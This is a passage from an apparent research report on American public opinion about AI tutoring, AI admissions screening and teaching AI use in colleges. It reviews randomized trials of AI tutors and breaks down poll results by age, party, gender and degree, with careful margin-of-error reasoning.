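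A third college trial complicates the advice to make students work alone first. Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 university students study an economics textbook for an exam and offered them cash for doing well. Some had only the book, some could consult an AI tutor after reading, and some had the tutor throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and students with unlimited access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait. However, the tutor answered questions about the reading, so the trial provides little evidence about homework, where getting an answer early replaces doing the exercise.

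Across this research, the average effect is positive but modest. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments and found an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations (SD), with a 95% range of 0.08 to 0.29. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies of programming courses and found an average effect of 0.14 SD, with a range of −0.18 to 0.47, which is compatible with no effect or some harm. Results varied widely across those ten studies, partly because some let students keep using AI during the test.

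The evidence is better for steering students away from ready-made answers. Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that randomly varied how learners used the same AI tool, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. In four of them, the steered students scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In one of the other two, students using a tutor with built-in guidance learned no more than those using ChatGPT. In the other, written advice reduced copying but did not raise exam scores.

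### When AI takes a person's place

Most of these trials compared AI with no AI. People who oppose AI tutoring may worry more about AI replacing a human, which fewer trials have tested.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known college trial, which took place in a Harvard physics course. In consecutive weeks, 194 students learned one topic from an AI tutor and another in a class where they worked on problems with instructors' help. They learned 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations more from the tutor, depending on the method of calculation, and most finished the tutor's lesson in less than an hour. The gain is several times the effect in the other college trials. But the trial covered only two lessons and tested students straight afterward, so it doesn't show what a semester without classes would do.

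*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors. The researchers work for Handshake AI, a company with an interest in the subject. Their 2,383 participants, mostly aged 18 to 23, took a practice test for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching videos unrelated to the exam. Afterward, they took another test with new questions.

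Students with AI tutors improved by 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. The AI result was 0.6 points lower than the result for human tutoring, with a 90% range from 2.2 points lower to 1.0 higher. Northcutt and colleagues had decided to call the two equivalent if the whole range fell within about 4 points of zero, which it did. They couldn't establish equivalence for the verbal questions alone. The comparison with unrelated videos also overstates the benefit of both kinds of tutoring, since a student without a tutor could have spent the hour studying.

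The AI tutors are cheaper than human tutors, costing between 7 cents and $21 per session to run, compared with a market rate of about $75 an hour for a human, so many students would realistically have no tutor without AI.

A college could also use AI tutors under human supervision. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of this approach by Google's LearnLM Team and the education company Eedi, with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Google's model drafted messages to pupils, and human tutors oversaw the drafts. Pupils who got these messages solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils whose human tutors worked without AI. The trial was small and both companies have products to sell, so it is better evidence that supervision is workable than that AI improves on human tutors.

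None of these trials measured what else students get from a human tutor, such as someone who notices when they stop turning up. In the trial across 19 universities, about a quarter of the instructors who used AI noticed changes in how students sought human help. One said fewer students were emailing about logistics or coming to office hours. That could mean less wasted time, or fewer students getting to know a professor. The trial found no clear effect on engagement or students' course evaluations.

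### What the trials leave unsettled

Many of the experiments were short. Students in Fischer and colleagues' experiment studied for 25 minutes, and the GRE students had one hour. The classes in Li and colleagues' trial used AI for a full term, but few had repeated it, so nobody knows whether the gain lasts after the novelty wears off or carries over into later courses.

Students in experiments may also try harder than they would on their own. Some could earn money based on their scores, and Northcutt and colleagues excluded people who made little effort or kept switching browser tabs. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring how well a tutor teaches, but colleges have to teach those students too.

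Who keeps using an AI tutor may matter more than its design. About half of the instructors in Li and colleagues' trial said that use was uneven, and one said that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once". If the heavy users are students who would have done well anyway, the tutor could raise the class average while widening the gap between stronger and weaker students, and the published averages don't rule this out. Dropout is a related problem. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 SD for pupils revising for GCSE science, the exams that English pupils take at about 16. But 31% of the 929 pupils who took the first test did not take the last one, and dropout was higher in the group without AI. If weaker pupils were more likely to leave one group than the other, the comparison is biased.

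The Turkish trial used GPT-4 and the Middlebury students had GPT-4o, both far behind current models. Newer models make fewer mistakes when explaining a problem, but they are also better at doing the whole assignment, so it isn't obvious whether the results would be better or worse with them. Even in the GRE study, which used models from 2026, students disputed about 11% of the answers to one model's math practice problems, though some of those students were surely wrong.

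Students are also poor judges of the benefit. At Middlebury, those who had studied without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 points, over six times the actual gain. Most respondents in the April survey had even less information to judge by, and the trial across 19 universities didn't come out until November. Its result weakens the case against AI tutors that instructors design and add to a normal course, but it doesn't support giving students a chatbot and cutting tutoring staff.

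### Why more people accepted tutoring than screening

Support was 14 points higher for AI tutoring (44%) than for AI screening (30%), a gap too large to be due to chance. The same people answered both questions, so the margin of error on the difference depends on how many supported both, which Quinnipiac didn't publish. The margin would be largest, at about 6 points, if nobody supported both.

Malloy, commenting for the Quinnipiac University Poll, interpreted the two results together as showing that Americans want colleges to "Keep it old school" and have people both select and tutor students. The totals don't show that most Americans hold both views. Since 59% opposed using AI for screening and 52% opposed it for tutoring, the share who opposed both could be anywhere from 11% (59 + 52 − 100) to 52%. The figure is probably toward the upper end, since people who distrust AI in one role tend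 to distrust it in another, but Quinnipiac would have to publish the overlap to confirm this.

Some respondents may oppose AI tutoring because they believe that chatbots make things up, or that students would use them to get out of work, rather than because they prefer human tutors. The PDK poll offers some evidence that a preference for humans isn't the main reason. In 2025, 60% supported AI tutoring but only 49% supported having AI prepare lesson plans, even though the question specified that teachers would review the plans. If people mainly wanted a human in charge, more of them should have supported the lesson plans than the tutoring.

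Differences in what is at stake fit the 14-point gap better. A bad hint from a tutor might waste a few minutes, and the student can check it with a classmate or a professor, whereas a bad score on an application could keep someone out of a college, and the applicant would probably never find out. Students can also ignore a tutor they don't like, at least if it isn't part of a graded assignment, but applicants can't opt out of screening without giving up on the college. Tutoring is for the student's benefit, while much of the benefit of screening goes to the admissions office.

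These explanations are hard to separate, because the two practices differ in all these ways. They are also guesses, since Quinnipiac didn't ask people for their reasons. Part of the gap may not reflect a preference for tutoring over screening, because twice as many people had no opinion on screening (10%) as on tutoring (5%), perhaps because they know less about how admissions offices work than about what tutors do.

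The switch from "do you" in the screening question to "would you" in the tutoring one could also have contributed, since "would" prompts people to imagine a future version, possibly one that works well. One word seems unlikely to have moved opinion by 14 points, but a pollster could check by giving each version to a random half of the sample. The same method would work for the larger gap in the question, with half of the respondents hearing about an AI tutor that replaces a help center's staff and the other half about one that students can choose to use when the center is closed.

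## How answers differed between groups of Americans

In the April Quinnipiac University Poll, adults aged 18 to 34, the group closest to college age, were the most opposed to AI screening and AI tutoring. They were the most doubtful age group on all four AI questions.

| Answer | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching AI use is important | 66% | 76% | 83% | 77% |
| *No opinion* | 2% | 1% | under 1% | 7% |
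| Students use AI to avoid learning | 58% | 48% | 43% | 35% |
| *No opinion* | 8% | 11% | 5% | 17% |
| Oppose AI screening | 66% | 57% | 58% | 52% |
| *No opinion* | 8% | 8% | 7% | 18% |
| Oppose AI tutoring | 63% | 48% | 51% | 43% |
| *No opinion* | 3% | 3% | 3% | 9% |

Doubt fell steadily with age only on the question about how students use AI. On tutoring, the three older groups were fairly evenly divided, while young adults opposed it by 63% to 35%. Two-thirds of young adults still wanted colleges to teach AI use, but another 20% said this was "not important at all", about twice the share among people aged 50 and over.

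On every question, the oldest group had the largest share of people with no opinion. This may make the group look less opposed to AI than it is, because people who don't answer aren't counted as opponents. Among those who gave an opinion on screening, 72% of young adults opposed it, compared with 62% or 63% in each of the three older groups. Excluding people with no opinion narrows the gap between the youngest and oldest groups from 14 points to about 8 on screening, from 20 to 17 on tutoring, and from 23 to 20 on students' use of AI.

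### How big a gap between age groups has to be

The margin of error is ±3.5 points for the whole sample and wider for smaller groups. Quinnipiac's release gives a subgroup margin only for degree holders, ±4.8 points. Quinnipiac University (2026) says in its May methodology sheet that margins for subgroups are "available upon request".

A rough calculation is still possible. The April survey had an effective sample size of about 784. If each of the four age groups made up a quarter of that, each would have an effective size of 196, and

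margin for one group = 1.96 × √(0.25/196) = 7.0 points

margin on the gap between two groups = √(7.0² + 7.0²) = 9.9 points

Two age groups therefore have to differ by roughly 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This assumes that each of the four groups was a quarter of the sample, which is reasonable. In each of the three younger groups, 71% to 75% had a job, compared with 21% of the oldest group and 60% of the whole sample, so the oldest group must have been about a quarter of the weighted sample. The effective sizes could still be uneven. If young adults were harder to reach and their effective size was only 150, the margin of error on the gap between them and another group would be 10.6 points.

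By this standard, young adults were clearly more opposed to tutoring than every older group, by at least 12 points. They were also clearly more likely than people over 50 to think students avoid learning, and less likely than people aged 50 to 64 to call teaching AI important. The 10-point gaps between young adults and people aged 35 to 49 on those two questions are borderline. On screening, young adults differed by more than 10 points only from the oldest group, and nearly half of that gap comes from people in that group who gave no opinion.

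Combining everyone aged 35 and over makes the comparison more precise, reducing the margin of error on the gap to about 8 points. Young adults were about 10 points more opposed to screening than the older group, so they probably dislike it more, but not by much.

Four questions and four age groups allow 24 comparisons between pairs of groups, and about one of them would exceed its margin of error by chance alone. The same people answered all four questions, so the four results don't independently confirm that young adults are more doubtful. If the interviewers happened to reach an unusually AI-averse set of young adults, all four results would have shifted together. Evidence from other samples is therefore more useful than the consistency within this one.

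### Young adults' doubts about AI in general

Other surveys show the same pattern on questions unrelated to college. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted in February and published in June. Of adults under 30, 48% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over. Adults under 30 were also the most likely to expect a negative effect on themselves (37%, against 28% to 30% in the older groups). With this larger sample, the margin of error on the gap between the youngest and oldest groups is about 5 points. The oldest were again the least certain, with 21% unsure about AI's effect on society and 29% unsure about its effect on them.

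The Bentley University and Gallup survey on business in society had a similar result. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. Among adults under 30, 20% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, compared with 27% of all adults. The figure for the younger group had been 30% a year earlier.

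Young adults have only recently become this wary of AI. In 2024, 27% of them thought AI did more harm than good. Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned than excited, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results by age. In 2024, 39% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, the lowest share of any age group, compared with 59% of people aged 65 and over. By June 2026, the share had risen to 55% among adults under 30 and was still 59% among the oldest group. If Quinnipiac had asked its four questions two years earlier, young adults might not have been the most doubtful group.

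Older Americans were at least as concerned about AI as younger Americans when Pew asked, but in Quinnipiac's April poll they were less likely to object to its use in colleges. Perhaps they were thinking of other dangers, such as scams or the loss of privacy, or had a less clear idea of how colleges would use AI.

### Why young adults might be more doubtful

Malloy attributed the age pattern to experience, pointing out that the group most skeptical about AI as a help to learning was the one "most likely to be familiar with the workings of AI in the classroom". That is a natural reading, although the 18-to-34 group is not a sample of students. Anyone in it who was 26 or older in April 2026 and had finished a four-year degree at 22 had probably graduated before ChatGPT came out, and those ages make up about half of the range. Others never went to college, and three-quarters of the group had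 jobs, though some of those with jobs would also have been studying.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults conducted in June and July by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, asked what effect AI would have on education and skill development over the next ten years. The answers can be used to test whether familiarity with AI makes people doubt it. If it does, the heaviest users should be the most negative.

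| Group | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Never used AI in the past month | 14% | 49% |
| Used it a few times or less | 23% | 42% |
| Used it many times or almost daily | 44% | 31% |
| Ages 18–29 | 21% | 51% |
| Ages 30–49 | 30% | 44% |
| Ages 50–64 | 29% | 37% |
| Ages 65 and over | 31% | 29% |

Heavy users of AI were the most positive, but adults under 30 were the most negative, even though they use AI more than people aged 65 and over. If views depended only on how much people used AI, about 39% of adults under 30 and 42% of those 65 and over would have expected a negative effect. The actual figures were 51% and 29%. Something other than use must explain the difference, and it must outweigh the tendency of users to like AI.

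The same tendency exists among young people. In Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29, 44% of daily users felt excited about AI, compared with 4% of those who never used it. People who like AI presumably use it more, so this doesn't show that using AI makes people more excited about it. Daily users' excitement also fell by 18 points in a year.

Schoolchildren also complicate Malloy's explanation, since they see AI in the classroom now. In the same Gallup survey, 74% of those still in school thought AI tools would probably make learning harder in the future, compared with 83% of the adults, according to Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026). The school students were also more likely to use AI at least weekly (56% compared with 48%). But high school differs from college, and people may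 not notice what they failed to learn in school until they have left.

A narrower, more convincing argument is that young adults may have based their opinion on what they saw other people do with AI, rather than on their own use. College students report far more misuse by their peers than by themselves, and recent graduates may remember their classmates in the same way. That would explain why the age gap was largest on whether students avoid learning. It would also explain some of the opposition to AI tutors, which people could see as another way to get answers, but it has little bearing on views about admissions offices using AI.

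Commentators most often cite fear for jobs as the explanation. Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher, said in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that young people's rising anger about AI may come from worse prospects for entry-level workers, and noted that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that about 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believe that they or someone they know has lost a job because of AI. It adds that unemployment among college graduates under 29 has risen from 3.1% before the pandemic to 3.7% since 2022, though remote work may be partly responsible.

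Young adults aren't consistently more pessimistic about jobs than older adults. McClain and Park reported that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, about the same as people aged 30 to 49 (74%) and 50 to 64 (72%). Bentley and Gallup found that 75% of the youngest group expected this, compared with 84% of people aged 45 to 59. In a May poll by CBS News (2026) and YouGov, adults under 30 were the least likely age group to expect job losses, at 57%. But Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation in the Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, and in the Annenberg survey 69% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect on employment, more than in any older group. The wording of the questions may matter, since someone can expect as many jobs as before but worse ones, or ones that are harder for a beginner to get.

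Worry about one's own job explains the April results even less well. In the earlier round of the Annenberg survey, in February and March, 44% of people aged 30 to 49 were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with 29% of adults under 30. Yet in April, half of people aged 35 to 49 called teaching AI use very important, and that age group was much more open to AI tutoring than young adults were. This makes sense, because people who expect AI to transform the job market have a reason to want students prepared for it. Fear for jobs might make young adults resent AI, but it doesn't readily explain why fewer of them want colleges to teach it.

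Another possible explanation is self-interest, since young adults are, or recently were, the people colleges would screen and tutor. If this were the main reason, the age gap should be largest on screening, where applicants have the most to lose. Of the three questions about AI's use, however, screening had the smallest gap between the youngest and oldest groups, and that gap shrank further when people with no opinion were excluded. Parents of applicants also have a stake in admissions, and many of them are in the middle age groups.

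Young people's politics explain very little of the age gaps. The Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026), a survey of registered voters in March, found that majorities of voters under 35 planned to vote for Democrats. In Quinnipiac's April poll, Democrats were 13 points more opposed than Republicans to both AI screening and AI tutoring. If young adults included 10 points more Democrats and 10 points fewer Republicans than other age groups, their opposition would be 0.10 × 13, or 1.3 points, higher. The actual age gaps are around ten times as large. Republicans and Democrats gave the same answer on whether students avoid learning, so party membership couldn't produce the age gap on that question.

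Many young adults are discontented with other institutions, but that discontent doesn't seem to extend to colleges. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), only 47% of Americans under 35 had a positive or neutral view of capitalism. In the April survey, however, young adults thought better of colleges than older people did. Sixty-seven percent said colleges improve students' ability to think independently, compared with 45% of people aged 50 to 64, and 89% of young degree holders said their degree had been worth the cost. People who value what college did for them may be more protective of it and so see AI as a threat, though this is speculation.

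A broad distrust of AI that has grown quickly since 2024 fits all four answers better than any explanation specific to college, but it doesn't explain where the distrust came from. The especially large gap on students' use could then come from what young adults have seen classmates do. Quinnipiac could test some of this with the data it already has by comparing young adults who attended college after 2022 with those who left earlier or never went. It asked degree holders what year they graduated, but only 13% of them graduated in 2020 or later, which is too few to conclude much.

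### Republicans and Democrats

Americans' views of AI in college differed much less by party than their views of college itself. The table compares the four AI questions with four others from the same survey.

| Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching AI use is important | 76% | 77% | 77% | 1 point |
| Students use AI to avoid learning | 45% | 45% | 51% | 0 |
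| Oppose AI screening | 54% | 67% | 60% | 13 |
| Oppose AI tutoring | 45% | 58% | 54% | 13 |
| Colleges help students think independently | 26% | 82% | 57% | 56 |
| Colleges have a positive influence on personal values | 25% | 70% | 48% | 45 |
| Foreign students are good for the country | 49% | 93% | 83% | 44 |
| The government should lend students more | 15% | 66% | 47% | 51 |

About three-quarters of both Republicans and Democrats wanted colleges to teach AI use, even though 39% of Republicans and only 3% of Democrats said colleges do a poor job of educating students. Most Republicans who think colleges damage students' independence of mind evidently still want them to teach AI use. Some Republicans may even prefer an AI tutor because they distrust the people who would otherwise teach, but the published totals can't confirm this.

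The two 13-point gaps between Republicans and Democrats are probably real, but they exceed the estimated margin of error by only about 3 points. Quinnipiac hasn't published the party shares for its April sample, but its May sample was 22% Republican and 26% Democratic. If April's shares were the same, its effective sample size would be about 172 Republicans and 204 Democrats, and the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 10 points.

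Democrats opposed AI tutoring by 58% to 37%, a lead larger than the margin of error. Republicans supported it by 51% to 45%, but it is unclear whether most Republicans support or oppose it. The survey included so few of them that the margin of error on their 6-point lead is about 15 points. Independents were slightly more likely than the other two groups to think students avoid learning, but that 6-point difference is also well within the margin of error.

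Democrats have also been warier of AI outside education. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious in September. In the CBS News poll, 74% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The parties' views may be diverging. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas two years earlier there was no meaningful difference. They count independents who lean toward a party as members of it and Quinnipiac does not, so the sizes of the gaps aren't directly comparable.

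### Men and women

Men were almost evenly split on AI tutoring, with 50% in support and 47% opposed, while women opposed it by 57% to 38%. If men and women each made up half of the effective sample, the margin of error for a difference between them is about 7 points, so the 10-point difference in opposition is probably real. The 3-point lead for tutoring among men is too small to tell whether more men support it than oppose it.

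More men than women supported screening (35% to 26%), but opposition was nearly the same, at 58% of men and 61% of women, because more women had no opinion. Men were also more likely to call teaching AI use very important (47% to 38%), but the gap shrinks to 4 points when "somewhat important" answers are included.

Women were more doubtful about AI than men, even though nearly as many of them used it. In the February Pew survey, 47% of women and 50% of men used chatbots, although more men used them daily. But 17% of women thought AI would have a positive effect on them personally, compared with 29% of men. For every kind of work listed in the Yale Youth Poll, including helping schoolchildren learn and deciding whom to hire, women were more likely than men to want no AI involved at all.

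Equal shares of men and women (47%) said students use AI to avoid learning, as did equal shares of Republicans and Democrats (45%). If this view of students were the main reason people oppose AI tutors, groups that disagree about tutors should also disagree about students. Age groups disagree about both, but men and women disagree only about tutors, as do Republicans and Democrats. Women and Democrats seem to have a different objection, perhaps to colleges giving a person's work to a machine.

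### Degree holders and people who hire

People with and without a degree differed clearly only on the question about teaching. Eighty-one percent of people with at least an associate's degree thought teaching AI use was important, compared with 70% of people without one. Quinnipiac's margin of error for degree holders is ±4.8 points, and the margin for everyone else would be about ±5.2 if the design effect is the same, so a gap between the two groups must be about 7 points to exceed sampling error. Degree holders were 6 points more likely to think students avoid learning and 6 points more opposed to screening, both just under that threshold. The two groups gave nearly the same answers on tutoring.

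Quinnipiac also compared employed people who are involved in hiring with those who aren't. The first group, 44% of employed respondents, includes anyone who interviews candidates or gives an opinion on them. In that group, 76% thought it important to teach AI use and 64% opposed AI screening, compared with 73% and 66% of other workers. None of the differences between the groups came close to the margin of error, which is about 9 points for such comparisons. The hiring group is too broad to represent employers who decide which skills to look for, but the results give no sign that people who assess job candidates are more eager than other workers for colleges to teach AI.

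Both working groups were more likely than the whole sample to think students avoid learning (55% and 53%, compared with 47%). The overall figure is lower because it also includes people without jobs. Most people aged 65 and over don't have a job, and that age group was the least likely to hold this view.

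## What other polls say about AI's effect on education

Most Americans think colleges should teach students to use AI, yet in the Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education, while 27% expected more good than harm. The March question asked about education without mentioning colleges. Other pollsters have asked about schools, degrees and students' learning, and their results help explain how so many people can hold both views.

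### How opinion changed in a year

Quinnipiac asked the same question a year earlier, in a survey of 1,562 adults from 3 to 7 April 2025. In that survey, 54% expected AI to do more harm than good, and 32% expected it to do more good than harm.

| Generation (year of birth) | More harm, April 2025 | More harm, March 2026 | More good, March 2026 | No opinion, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 54% | 64% | 27% | 9% |
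| Gen Z (1997 or later) | 64% | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 53% | 66% | 27% | 7% |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 53% | 67% | 26% | 7% |
| Baby Boomers (1946–1964) | 51% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 42% | 47% | 24% | 30% |

The 10-point rise is too large to be due to chance. Quinnipiac's margin of error for the 2025 survey, ±2.5 points, matches the formula for 1,562 unweighted interviews, so it leaves out the design effect. With the same design effect as the March survey, the margin would have been about ±3.1 points, and the margin on the change between the two surveys would be about ±4.5 points. Some of the rise comes from a drop in the share of people with no opinion, from 15% to 9%. Among people who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 63% to 70%.

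Pessimism rose most among Millennials and Gen X, by 13 and 14 points. Those changes are unlikely to be chance, since the margin for a generation that makes up a quarter of the sample is about 9 points. Gen Z's 4-point rise could easily be chance. By March 2026, Millennials and Gen X had caught up with Gen Z, which was already the most pessimistic generation in 2025. Young adults' doubts about AI in education therefore predate the April survey by at least a year.

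Views of AI in general worsened over the same period. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and that the Bentley-Gallup survey recorded a smaller rise, from 31% to nearly 40%, in the share who thought AI did more harm than good. People may therefore have become more pessimistic about education without having heard anything new about classrooms. Even so, in March more people expected AI to do more harm than good in education (64%) than in daily life (55%) or health care (45%).

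In its April 2025 survey, Quinnipiac also asked how concerned people were that AI would "diminish" the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves. Fifty-four percent were very concerned and 29% somewhat concerned, 83% in all. Gen Z was just as likely as everyone else to be concerned, but a smaller share (44%) were very concerned. Respondents could only say how much they worried about this harm, so someone who expected AI to sharpen young people's thinking could only answer "not concerned at all". The 83% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people expect the harm to happen. Quinnipiac did not repeat the question in March.

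### Why the April questions can't show a trend

The Quinnipiac University Poll published no earlier figures with its four AI questions in April 2026, so it is unclear whether the 74% who wanted AI taught was a rise or a fall. The worsening view of AI in education doesn't show which it was, because people who become more worried about AI might want students kept away from it or might want colleges to prepare them for it.

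In April 2025, 30% of Americans were comfortable with companies using AI to screen job applications, and 64% were not. A year later, 30% supported colleges using it to screen applications from students, and 59% opposed it. The similar results suggest that people dislike AI screening in general, not just in admissions. They don't show that opinion held steady, because the first question was about comfort with employers' use of AI and the second was about support for colleges' use of it.

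In 2025, Quinnipiac asked about AI and "medical advances", and 59% expected more good than harm. In 2026, it asked about "health care" instead, and 43% did. The wording can affect the answers, so the 16-point difference doesn't show that optimism fell by that much. Quinnipiac's March release compares the 2025 and 2026 results for education and daily life, but not for these two questions.

If Quinnipiac repeats the April questions with a sample of the same size and design, the share of people giving a particular answer will have to change by about 5 points to exceed the margin of error.

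### Polls about colleges

The think tank New America asked about AI in higher education two years before Quinnipiac did. *Varying Degrees 2024* (Nguyen, Fishman and Cheche, 2024) describes its annual survey, which covered 1,705 adults and included AI for the first time that year. *Americans Are Skeptical About AI Use in Higher Education* (Sawyer, 2024) reports that 53% thought students' use of AI has a negative impact on their learning, 27% thought it could be positive, and 18% saw no impact. People were slightly less negative about faculty and staff using AI. Forty-six percent thought this would harm the support students get, a third expected students to benefit, and 19% saw no impact.

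The difference between New America's 53% and the 47% who told Quinnipiac that students use AI to avoid learning probably comes from the wording. New America asked about AI's effect on learning and let people say that it makes no difference, while Quinnipiac asked what students use AI for. Quinnipiac repeated its question on education, and the answers suggest that Americans have become less relaxed about students' use of AI, even though the 53% might suggest the opposite.

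In a newer poll, Gallup asked whether college degrees would become more or less important over the next five years as AI becomes more widely used. *Confidence in U.S. Higher Education Slips Back Slightly* (Gallup, July 2026) reports that 46% expected degrees to become less important (17% "much less"), 20% expected them to become more important, and 33% expected no change. Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone from 1 to 15 June, and the margin of error was ±4 points, including the design effect.

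People could expect AI to make degrees less important because graduates will know less, because AI will do the work that graduates do now, or because employers will test skills directly, so this result doesn't show how many think AI will harm learning. The answers also varied greatly with people's confidence in higher education. Among those with little confidence in it, 64% expected degrees to lose importance, compared with 32% of those who were confident.

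Few people seem to blame AI for their low opinion of colleges. When Gallup asked people who lacked confidence in higher education for their reasons, 2% mentioned AI, compared with 31% who mentioned political agendas and 30% who cited cost. This was the first year that enough people mentioned AI for Gallup to report it.

### Polls about schools

Pollsters have asked more often about AI in elementary and secondary schools than in colleges. The Century Foundation (2026), a progressive think tank, commissioned Morning Consult to survey 2,002 registered voters online from 21 to 24 May. Eighty-five percent were concerned that students finish assignments with AI but don't learn the material, including 60% who were very concerned. As with Quinnipiac's question about thinking for oneself, most people would probably be concerned about this whether they think it is common or rare.

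The survey also gave voters three options for new classroom technologies such as AI:

- 49% wanted schools to keep technology and AI to a minimum, with government rules limiting their use.
- 28% wanted schools to embrace technology and AI that is proven to boost learning, with rules and standards.
- 23% wanted schools to be free to use it as they judge best, without new government rules.

The Century Foundation adds the first two options together and concludes that 77% want government rules. The foundation itself argues for such rules and calls the present situation a "wild west". Adding the last two instead shows that 51% did not choose to keep AI to a minimum. The options also tie limits on AI to government action, so none of them fit a voter who wanted each school to set its own strict limits. Because they combine AI with other technology, some of the 49% who did choose the minimum may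 have been thinking mainly of laptops.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to want technology and AI kept to a minimum (54% vs. 47%), but in the March survey, Democrats were more likely to expect AI to do more harm than good in education (70% vs. 61%). Expecting harm and wanting limits appear to be different attitudes, at least when the limits also apply to other technology in schools.

Most adults in a September poll by NBC News and SurveyMonkey thought AI was doing more harm than good in education, according to Aggie 96's *Most Americans Think AI Is Doing More Harm Than Good In Schools* (2026). That article, on a radio station's website, gives no percentages, sample size or question wording, so it supports only the direction of the result. It also reports that a growing number of people think schools that avoid AI will help students develop better. When an earlier NBC poll offered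 a similar choice, 53% thought schools that integrate AI prepare students better for the future, and 47% thought this of schools that prohibit it, according to KYMA's *NBC News poll shows Americans’ views on AI*. The reported figures include no undecided respondents.

By September, the country's two largest school districts had restricted AI. Los Angeles had adopted a moratorium on students' use of it, and New York City had banned AI tools in elementary and middle schools (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). Shortly after New York's decision, the Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026) reported that 75% of parents supported a pause and 25% opposed it. The institute is a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, and its figures also add up to 100% without counting anyone as unsure.

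Parents appeared less hostile to AI when asked about lessons on using it responsibly. Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI*, published in August 2026, reports on a December 2025 survey of 720 parents and caregivers of children aged 12 to 18, drawn from a panel that NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruits at random. Asked how schools should teach responsible AI use, 57.6% wanted it in all classes, 28.8% only in specific classes such as computer science, and 13.5% not at all. They were divided on whether AI would help (34.0%) or harm (36.2%) the quality of their child's education in the long run, and 17.4% did not know yet. More than one in four named cheating and plagiarism as their top concern, ahead of data privacy and harm to learning.

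Voters' support for AI in schools depends greatly on what students would do with it. Change Research surveyed 2,006 registered voters from 13 to 17 July for *80% Support Banning or Restricting Phones in Schools* (2026).

| What students would use AI for | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a topic | 63% | 34% |
| Checking grammar or fixing mistakes in their own writing | 56% | 41% |
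| Studying or reviewing for a test | 52% | 44% |
| Brainstorming | 49% | 45% |
| Writing assignments or producing answers | 12% | 85% |

In the April survey, 44% supported AI tutoring and 52% opposed it, the exact reverse of Change Research's result for studying. This is surprising because an AI tutor is largely a way of studying with AI. But Change Research described something students do, while Quinnipiac described something colleges do to students, and people may have imagined the college's version as replacing a teacher. It seems unlikely that the results differ because Change Research asked about schools and Quinnipiac about colleges, since people would then have to be more willing to have AI help a 12-year-old than a 20-year-old.

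### Expecting harm while wanting AI taught

At first sight, the 64% who expected harm in March and the 74% who wanted AI taught in April could be largely different people. They can't be. Even if everyone who did not expect harm wanted AI taught, that would account for only 36 of the 74 points. The other 38 would have to come from people who did expect harm:

64% + 74% − 100% = 38%

Allowing for the margin of error in both surveys, at least a third of Americans held both views, and the share could be as high as about two-thirds. This assumes that opinion changed little in the three weeks between the surveys. The conflict is much weaker for people who called teaching AI "very important". They were 42% of the April sample, so the same calculation gives a minimum overlap of only 6%.

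Surveys that asked the same people both kinds of question found many who viewed AI negatively but still wanted its responsible use taught, so differences between samples can't explain the apparent contradiction. In the Child Trends survey, 36.2% of parents expected harm but only 13.5% wanted no teaching of responsible AI use. At least 22.7% of parents, or more than six in ten of those who expected harm, therefore still wanted it taught. Teachers gave similar answers in an NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 people who work in elementary and secondary schools, which Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) describes. Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students’ critical thinking* reports that 55% saw AI as mostly a shortcut for students to avoid work and about three in four thought their school should teach responsible use, so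 at least 30% or so must have thought both.

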